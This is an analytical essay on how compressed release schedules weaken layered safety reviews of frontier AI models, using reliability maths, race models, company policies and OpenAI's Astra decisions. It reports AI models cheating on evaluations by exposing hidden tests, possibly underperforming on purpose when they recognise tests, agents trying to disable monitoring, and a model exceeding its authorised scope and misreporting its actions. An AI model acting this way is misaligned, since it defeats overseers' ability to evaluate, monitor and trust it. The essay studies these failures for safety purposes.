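Automation has already made parts of the work faster. Google DeepMind uses automated tests alongside red-teaming by specialists, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to switch the monitoring off. Once a developer has built a collection of such incidents, it can reuse it for every new model with little extra work.

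AI models can also read far more test records than people can. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This saved time in the analysis step, where extra compute normally helps least. METR staff still make the final decision on flagged runs in its standard test, so a large batch of flags can delay the results even when the software flags runs quickly.

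Letting automated reviewers make the decisions as well would save more time, but they have to look at the evidence before judging it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests whether models do this when looking is optional. Its benchmark, SAFE, puts a model in charge of launching a product in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The model can launch immediately or first inspect a safety report, sometimes for a deduction of points. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling the launch earns nothing.

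Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the report in 96% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and OpenAI's older o3 in 48%. All four inspected more often when the possible harm was severe. Raising the likelihood of a problem from 10% to 70% had much less effect, increasing inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The models' main weakness was failing to inspect. When they did inspect, they usually responded well, and halted the launch in 88% to 100% of the cases that required it.

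In a separate set of 50 scenarios, every model always inspected when inspecting was free and created no further duties. When it cost 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Tafveez had chosen some of these scenarios because the models' decisions were easy to sway, so the rates would probably differ in a typical set.

Skipping the inspection was sometimes the better choice under the benchmark's rules. If there is a 10% chance of a problem that would certainly cause a failure, launching without inspecting earns 75 points on average, while inspecting first earns 30 after the 60-point deduction for the inspection. If the chance is 70%, inspecting is better. A model maximizing its score would therefore have responded much more to the likelihood of a problem than these models did.

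Tafveez tested launch decisions in written scenarios, so the results don't show how the same models would perform as safety reviewers. They do suggest that a developer who automates a review on a tight schedule should make each inspection compulsory and not count it against the reviewing model's time or computing budget. When the instructions said that asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review, three of the four models inspected almost every time, even though the review might cancel the project. Tafveez suggests that this wording may have made inspection look like a required procedure, but did not test that explanation separately.

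### Why models that recognise tests take longer to review

Provided the elicitation was good, a low score on a dangerous task used to be a fairly clear sign that the model couldn't do it. Now the model may instead have noticed the test and held back. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations. To check for this, analysts need to read the model's reasoning, compare its behaviour in similar situations that do not look like tests, and perhaps build new tasks.

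Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its practice submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR's time-horizon estimate was inconclusive and depended heavily on how it scored the runs where the model cheated. Excluding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

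More runs of the same tasks might not help, since the model could cheat again. Testers may have to repair the tasks and start over. In the 26-day schedule, a team that discovers this at the end of the analysis step has used 18 days and may need to return to design. Apollo decided against doing that with Claude Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If that continues, a review that took two weeks for last year's model may take longer for this year's, even with better tools.

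### Signs that a review was cut to fit

Developers seldom announce that they shortened a review to meet a launch date, but the published results can give it away.

One sign that a review had too little time is that it used only old tests. Charnock and colleagues note that testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tools and public benchmarks. Reusing a test makes sense for comparing a new model with its predecessor, but the results are less informative if the new model gets nearly everything right or often remarks that it is being tested. High scores may also mean that the model has seen the test before. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

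A missing retest is more serious. A report may describe a dangerous behaviour and the developer's repair but give no results for the repaired model, so readers cannot tell whether the repair worked. Because the retest comes last, it is the easiest step to lose when earlier ones run late.

When results come from an earlier checkpoint, the developer should also state what changed after the test and repeat the most important tasks on the final version. Testing earlier checkpoints is normal practice. SecureBio, for example, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, according to miclchen. An auditor can start by asking when the developer saved the tested checkpoint and when it last changed the released model.

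## How one deadline weakens several safeguards at once

Layered safeguards help because, if a developer cuts one check short, another may still catch the flaw it missed. The best-known image of this idea comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice, such as an alarm, a trained operator or a written procedure, has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up.

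How much protection the layers give depends on why their holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* sets out the usual reading of the metaphor, in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. The layers are then independent, so one layer's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing, and the probability that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) works out the two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, the same as for a single safeguard.

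Most real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. The engineers Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the general rule for two safeguards, A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, if A has failed)

Suppose safeguards A and B each fail 10% of the time, but B fails half the time when A has failed. They then fail together in 5% of cases, five times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

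Reason blamed accidents on "latent conditions" as well as chance. These are weaknesses that come from the decisions of designers, procedure writers and senior managers, sometimes years before an accident. Such decisions can leave staff rushed, tired or short-handed, and can create lasting defects, such as alarms that nobody trusts. A release date that executives set without asking how long the checks take fits this description.

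### What an earlier date does to each layer

The hypothetical coding agent described earlier uses another employee's password when it lacks a permission. Its developer plans three safeguards against this. A red team looks for the behaviour so that engineers can train it away, a filter blocks the use of other people's passwords, and a monitor alerts staff if the agent tries to use one.

Executives then bring the launch forward by three weeks, and this one decision weakens all three layers. The red team loses most of its testing days, and the engineers have no time to retrain the agent and test it again. The monitoring staff set their alarm levels using records from the previous model, because the new one has not yet produced enough.

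Reliability engineers call this a common cause, and Rausand and Lundteigen split it into two parts. The root cause is the basic reason for the failure, here the earlier date. A coupling factor is a feature the components share that exposes them all to that cause. The same tired people may run the tests and tune the filter, and every team may be working from the same early checkpoint. Rausand and Lundteigen were describing equipment such as valves and pressure sensors, but their coupling factors, which include shared staff, procedures, software and environment, also apply to a safety review.

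A failure can also spread from one layer to the next, which engineers treat separately as a cascading failure. If the red team tries only 20-minute tasks, it never sees the agent take a password, so it has no examples to give the people building the filter and the monitor. Those teams could miss the behaviour even with plenty of time, so they need examples from another source more than they need extra days.

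### Three checks with less time

A small calculation shows how quickly the protection can disappear. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a model has one dangerous flaw, any of three independent checks could find it, and the developer stops the release if one does. Suppose also that a team that has not yet found the flaw has the same chance of finding it each day. The chance that a check still misses the flaw after t days is then:

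Miss probability = e^(−kt)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and k measures how fast the check finds the flaw. If the check misses the flaw 10% of the time when it has 20 days, k is about 0.115, which means an 11% chance of finding the flaw each day. With only 5 days, the check misses the flaw 56% of the time.

With 20 days each, all three checks miss the flaw in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With 5 days each, they all miss it in about 18%. A manager who looks at each check separately sees its chance of missing the flaw rise about sixfold, but the chance that all three miss it rises almost 180-fold. If the developer shortens only one check to 5 days, the chance that all three miss the flaw is still just 0.6%.

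### Adding a common cause

The calculation so far treats the checks as independent, and checks with the same deadline, staff and checkpoint probably are not. A standard way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, written β (beta), comes from a common cause that defeats every component at once. The remaining failures are independent. For three checks that each have a miss probability of m:

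Joint miss probability ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)³

If β is 10%, all three checks miss the flaw in about 1.1% of cases at 20 days and about 19% at 5 days. (The formula is an approximation, and a stricter version gives 20% at 5 days.) The common cause makes little difference on the short schedule, because each check is already likely to fail on its own. But on the full schedule it raises the joint miss rate elevenfold, from the 0.1% a developer would get by multiplying three 10% miss rates.

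The next table compares several ways of arranging the checks. Where the checks get different amounts of time, the last column estimates the common-cause part using the geometric mean of the miss probabilities, as Rausand and Lundteigen do.

| Checks and time | All miss, no common cause | All miss, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks, 20 days each | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Two with 20 days, one with 5 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
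| One with 20 days, two with 5 | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Three checks, 5 days each | 18% | 19% |
| Four checks, 5 days each | 10% | 12% |
| Six checks, 5 days each | 3.2% | 7.3% |

With the common cause included, a developer with three rushed checks can lower the chance that every check misses a problem from 19% to 12% by adding a fourth check on the same deadline, or to 5.5% by giving one of the existing checks its 20 days back.

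This comparison is a little unfair, since restoring a check takes 15 more days of testing and a new short check takes only five. Without a common cause, only the total number of testing days matters in this model, so three extra short checks would do as well as one restored check. With a common cause, restoring a check does better, because adding short checks cannot bring the joint miss rate below 5.6%, the share of cases in which the common cause makes all of them fail. A restored check helps even more if it also has its own staff and data. If the common cause cannot affect it at all, the joint miss rate falls to about 3.1%.

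### How far to trust the calculation

The weakest assumption is that every day of testing is as useful as the last. Testers may find nearly everything they are going to find in the first few days. Suppose a check can never find 10% of flaws but finds the rest very quickly, with k at 0.7. It still misses about 10% after 20 days, but only 13% after 5 days. Three independent checks of this kind would all miss a flaw in 0.2% of cases on the short schedule, compared with 18% in the original calculation. The damage from a shorter schedule therefore depends heavily on how quickly checks find flaws, and nobody has published that curve for AI safety checks.

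Faster testing would also help, as OpenAI argued when defending its shorter reviews. In the calculation, automation fully offsets a cut from 20 days to 5 if it lets each check find flaws four times as fast. That speedup is possible for some flaws, and a developer could test for it by running the old and new methods on the same model. It is less plausible for flaws that appear only in long tasks or in laboratory work with people.

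Some flaws stay hidden however long the same kind of testing continues. A model that reliably recognises tests may behave as well on the twentieth day as on the first. If the same 10% of flaws are invisible to all three checks, the share that all three miss cannot fall below 10%, however much time the developer allows. The developer then needs a different kind of test, because extra days for the existing ones would do little to help.

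Even checks that share no staff or data can fail together, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose each check misses 1% of easy flaws and 19% of hard ones, and half of all flaws are hard. Each check misses 10% of flaws on average, but 0.34% of flaws get past all three checks, more than three times the 0.1% that multiplying the averages would give. So even well-separated checks are likely to be somewhat weaker together than their average miss rates suggest.

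The 10% share for the common cause is also a guess. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the beta-factor model the de facto choice for such calculations because IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, considers it. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the standard's checklist gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves, while an older checklist goes up to 30%. They also report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary. Neither range comes from teams testing AI models. With a 30% share, the joint miss would be about 3% at 20 days and 23% at 5 days.

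The model also assumes that any common cause defeats every layer at once, which overstates the risk if tired staff spoil two checks but do the third properly. Time pressure does not always make a safety system fail, either. Reason describes air traffic control centres, nuclear power plants and US Navy aircraft carriers that did exacting work under considerable time pressure for years with almost no catastrophic failures. Their staff expected errors, rehearsed how to respond to them and let the experts on the spot take control at busy times. AI developers can borrow these habits but should not count on the same results, because a new frontier model is less familiar to them than a busy night is to air traffic controllers.

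The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. But whatever the numbers, a common cause sets a minimum risk that adding layers that share the cause cannot lower.

### Whether AI safeguards share weaknesses

Alignment is one of the safeguards that developers rely on. Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven alignment methods, which are meant to make models behave as intended. They asked which of seven conditions could make each method fail.

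Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate the model's answers; in another, an AI system does the rating; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
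- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lessons for new situations.

A developer that stacks these three methods has fewer layers of protection than it seems. Other combinations look better in theory. Dung and Mai suggest pairing AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, which detects and changes patterns inside the model. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, even though representation engineering could miss it, and representation engineering covers most of debate's weak points. But debate has not yet been shown to work in a leading model, and Scientist AI is the only one of the seven methods that avoids the problem of wrong lessons. It would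 replace agents with a system that only explains and answers questions, and would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future.

Dung and Mai treat a method's "safety tax", the burden of using it, including delay, as a weakness in its own right because a company may refuse to accept it. A tight release date therefore favours methods that add little delay and are already in place, and in their analysis these methods tend to fail together.

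Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. They measured no failure rates and left out safety evaluations and monitoring, so their findings do not show how often alignment would fail at the same time as the other layers. They expect evaluations and monitoring to add useful variety because these approaches work so differently.

Evidence on those other layers is mostly indirect. Claude Opus 4.6's skill at recognising tests could undermine many behavioural tests at once, whoever runs them. Anthropic also used the model to debug its evaluation software, which is another possible link between tests. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that internal red teams share a blind spot because most of their members are adult technical professionals who test for the failures they can imagine. They focus on harm to groups such as children and older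 people and don't measure the effect, but their argument could apply to other kinds of flaw, and five testers from different backgrounds may well find more than ten similar ones.

### Counting the layers that remain separate

A reviewer can look for shared causes without knowing any of the probabilities. The reviewer lists every layer that is meant to stop one particular harm, then writes down four things for each: whether its time shrinks if the release date moves forward, who works on it, which model they test or use, and where their data comes from. Layers with an important entry in common count as one. For the coding agent that takes passwords, the list might look like this:

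| Layer | Earlier release cuts its time? | People | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests and retraining | Yes | Safety team | Early checkpoint | Red-team examples |
| Filter | Yes | Safety team | Early checkpoint | Red-team examples |
| Monitor | Yes | Security team | Early checkpoint | Red-team examples |
| Access limits on stored passwords | No, already in place | IT department | None | Ordinary security tests |

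The developer has four layers of safeguards, but only two are independent. The access limits are one, and the other three layers together count as the second, even though the monitor has different staff. To get a third independent layer, the developer could have the security team collect its own examples, test the monitor on the final version of the agent, and finish that work regardless of the launch date. A second filter from the safety team would not increase the number of independent layers.

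This way of counting is deliberately strict, since layers with one thing in common may still catch different flaws. It also doesn't measure quality, and a layer that is separate but useless should not count.

After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from the systems where it trains and tests models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reliability engineers would call those shared services a coupling factor. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened the systems and expanded monitoring, which eased the time pressure on several safeguards at once.

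Other changes may make safeguards depend on each other in new ways. OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that read activity inside the model and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that the company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model comes from the same family as the one it watches, the two may share a weakness. OpenAI also notes that a monitor works better when a model states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. A change in training that made the model less open about its intentions would therefore weaken the monitor, even if nobody altered the monitor itself.

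If a developer has the resources, planting known flaws gives better evidence than a list. Suppose staff plant 100 flaws in test versions of a model and two checks each miss ten of them. If the checks were independent, both would miss only about one flaw. If both miss the same six, the second check misses 60% of the flaws that the first one missed, so it is a much weaker backup than its 90% success rate suggests. Staff can repeat the exercise with 5 days of testing and with 20 to see how much the extra days help.

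## Whether reviewers can still stop a release when competitors are ahead

Planted flaws can show whether a check would catch a problem, but not whether executives would then hold the model back. Many people doubt that they would if a rival was about to release something better. These skeptics argue that a delay loses a developer customers and standing, and does little for the public because rivals don't slow down. Every developer can work this out, so each one relaxes its review a little, which gives the others more reason to relax theirs.

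### What a delay costs, and whether rivals slow down

Developers release models often. NDTV cites a Nikkei count of 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese AI companies in September 2026. NDTV estimates that the large US developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants that month, and reports that President Trump told them "whoever wins AI, wins".

It is harder to estimate how much a few weeks of extra review would reduce a lab's chance of beating its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. A lab's chance of winning depends on when it reaches a very advanced level of AI, and in the baseline a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a lab that arrives one month behind two rivals who are tied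 with each other wins 31.7% of the time instead of 33.3%, and a lab that arrives three months behind them wins 28.5%.

Gan set the value of a head start so that the labs in the model would race at an assumed speed, so these figures are not market data. Even with that value, a lab loses less than two percentage points by waiting a month. An executive who claims that three more weeks of testing would lose the race is assuming that a head start is worth far more than it is in Gan's model.

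Critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader achieves. AI products also have few network effects, the advantages a product gains from having many users, so an early lead does not lock customers in. This is a good reason not to fear permanent defeat, but a developer whose model is late may still lose sales in the short term, because customers can switch easily.

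The claim that rivals carry on when one lab slows down is roughly right in Gan's model. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that binds all three stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the probability to 6%. The 75% comes from another group's worked scenario, so only the comparison between the two probabilities matters here. If a single lab adopts the slower pace, the other two slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under the common rule.

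Rivals may also speed up when a developer slows down. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the other two speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each surviving lab is worth without it. If the prize is worth more than that, they slow down a little. So a developer that delays a release cannot assume that its rivals will keep their pace or slow down too.

### The race model

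The best-known formal version of the argument, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older than the safety policies of today's AI companies. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

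A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

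s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Once safety is below its maximum, doubling the number of teams cuts safety in half. A team with many rivals will probably not be the one whose carelessness matters, so it has less reason to be careful.

The next table gives the probability of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping all safety.

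| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge usually raises the risk because some teams learn that they would gain by cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. But if enmity and μ are both 0.5, two teams that know both capabilities face a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the weak teams that take risks are unlikely to win.

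*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a more recent model in which adding competitors also reduces safety. The industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and the share spent on speed grows with the number of firms. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

Review time is one of the things a team could give up in this model, but the model only loosely resembles actual AI development. Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race in which each team chooses its level of safety once and the winner takes everything, whereas AI developers release systems several times a year, watch what their rivals do and can change course.

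### Later models with more room for restraint

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing for a military technology, where luck means that the highest score does not always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. If decisiveness is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Otherwise, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a large gap between them compete less. Whether openness about progress makes review harder therefore depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

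Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can adjust their speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit, but they sometimes hold back because racing also endangers their own future income.

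The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, the firms race. In a middle range, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high, only keeping pace with safety is sustainable. For example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety. Both would be better off keeping pace with safety once racing carried a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5% a year, but in the middle range they might still get stuck racing.

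This qualifies the argument that competition defeats review. Competition is least likely to defeat a review when reviewers find a danger to the developer's own business, such as a model that might attack the company's customers, and most likely to when they find a harm to other people from which the developer would lose little. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 model's result, that ignorance was safest, and the difference comes largely from letting the firms respond to each other.

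There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a repeated game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

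The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The participants were not AI executives, and each risked only a personal setback, not a shared disaster. Still, the pattern suggests that competitors' apparent shortcuts may put more pressure on a review than their lead does.

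### What the written rules allow

The companies' own policies openly address competitive pressure. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

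OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. That argument is plausible for misuse, since a criminal refused by one model can try another. It is weaker for a model that acts on its own against its operators, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make OpenAI's less dangerous. Some of the conditions also give less protection than they appear to, because OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and safeguards "stronger than the other developer's" could still be weak if the other developer has almost none.

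The clause covers the strength of safeguards, not the time or thoroughness of testing, so it doesn't justify skipping an evaluation because a rival has launched, and a reviewer at OpenAI could fairly say so. The duty to acknowledge any change also gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI may remove the clause when it rewrites the framework.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy withdrew an earlier promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic's reason was that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports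 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's written policy gives its reviewers the least support when a competitor is level or ahead, which is when they are likely to need it most. Nathan Calvin fairly complains that the policy no longer commits the company to stop on its own. Anthropic's argument also has some force, since a pause by one lab achieves much less than a common rule in Gan's model. But such a pause would make the world less safe only if rivals sped up, or were so much more careless that their gain in influence outweighed the pause. Anthropic has since held its models six weeks behind schedule, which suggests that it is more cautious in practice than its policy requires, but its reviewers still cannot point to a rule that would force another delay.

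Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. The company describes some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this passage doesn't include a promise to announce a change or to stay stricter than the least careful rival.

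The heads of both companies have said that they would rather slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In this second model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop as well. If they have too little trust in each other's rationality, they never stop. The industry's proposals for a common pace are attempts to build that trust, but a reviewer assessing a model this month can rely only on the company's own rules.

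### A launch that went ahead and two that did not

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the usual example of a release schedule overriding safety review. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts an earlier report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. The team reportedly had little time for them, and an unnamed source said, "We basically failed at the process."

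This account describes a rushed review that came second to the launch date, not a dangerous finding that managers overrode. Hurried testers may never find a danger that would force executives to decide whether to stop the release. According to the same article, GPT-4's testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, too late for a review lasting a few days.

OpenAI handled Astra differently two years later. On August 6, 2026, it concluded from several days of internal evaluations that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities, and it announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

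OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and added monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. It did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. This is useful under time pressure, because a rule requiring proof would have let work continue while testing was inconclusive.

Astra later scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted a large training run for future versions four days earlier.

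The review took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to approval. OpenAI's case for approval included better results on several tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test tempted the model to attack the systems around it instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. However, the company was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming when it announced its conclusion. This may have been an extra precaution, and OpenAI had promised to keep fixing whatever it found, but those results could not have informed the decision.

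On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that respects its limits may also give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

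Academics welcomed the decision but could not assess it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that OpenAI had not publicly defined what staying within scope means, and argued for independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the decision was right but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

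ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, which gave him a reason to stress Meta's caution, so his statement is weaker evidence than a published threshold or test result.

### What the stops have in common

The table compares the three OpenAI decisions on the conditions that might explain why the company held back in 2026.

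| Condition | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Astra, August 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Released | Delayed, then released | Withheld |
| Written rule | Preparedness Framework in force | Critical threshold for hacking | A "bar" that OpenAI has not defined publicly |
| Recent public incident | None comparable | Hugging Face attack in July | Hugging Face attack, and agents' visits to US government websites |
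| Earlier model to sell | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |

A written rule was not enough by itself. OpenAI had already published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before the GPT-4o launch. The threshold for hacking clearly helped with Astra, because it set out what had to happen once staff suspected a Critical capability. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without citing a published threshold.

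Having another model to sell doesn't distinguish the cases either, although it probably made the later decisions less costly. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, with much of the growth following the release of GPT-5.6 five weeks earlier. A company with sales like these can afford to wait for its next model. The same article puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $47 billion in May, so OpenAI delayed Astra while a competitor was ahead of it, at least in sales. The delay is evidence against the claim that no developer will hold back a model while falling behind competitors.

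The clearest difference is that OpenAI made both of the later decisions within about three months of its agents' attack on another company, while politicians and reporters were watching closely. Axios reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay. The incident may have changed the company's standards for good, or its willingness to stop a release may fade as attention does, and two cases are too few to tell which.

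The type of flaw may also have mattered. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's reputation as well as the public. A harder test of reviewers' power would be a flaw that customers would never notice, in a model the company urgently needed, and none of these cases clearly fits that description.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

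In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Dent (2026) summarised the report for Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had dissolved two other safety teams in earlier years.

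OpenAI denies the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said its research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article on August 18 and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by then.

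Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree about whether the staff now handling these risks still form a team, but this matters less than whether they can stop a launch.

A central safety team can see when several moderate risks add up to a serious one, and everyone knows who is responsible if it gives no warning. But it may be remote from the engineers, who can ignore its warnings. Specialists inside the product teams understand the models better, though they may find it harder to oppose colleagues with a launch to meet. OpenAI's record since the change is somewhat reassuring, because it slowed Astra about a week after the reported reorganisation and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Those decisions show that someone could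 still delay or withhold a release, but not whether the new structure made that easier or harder.

### Questions for an outsider to ask

Finally, a review's chance of stopping a flaw depends on whether a bad finding halts the next step. Outsiders cannot measure this directly, but they can ask for evidence.

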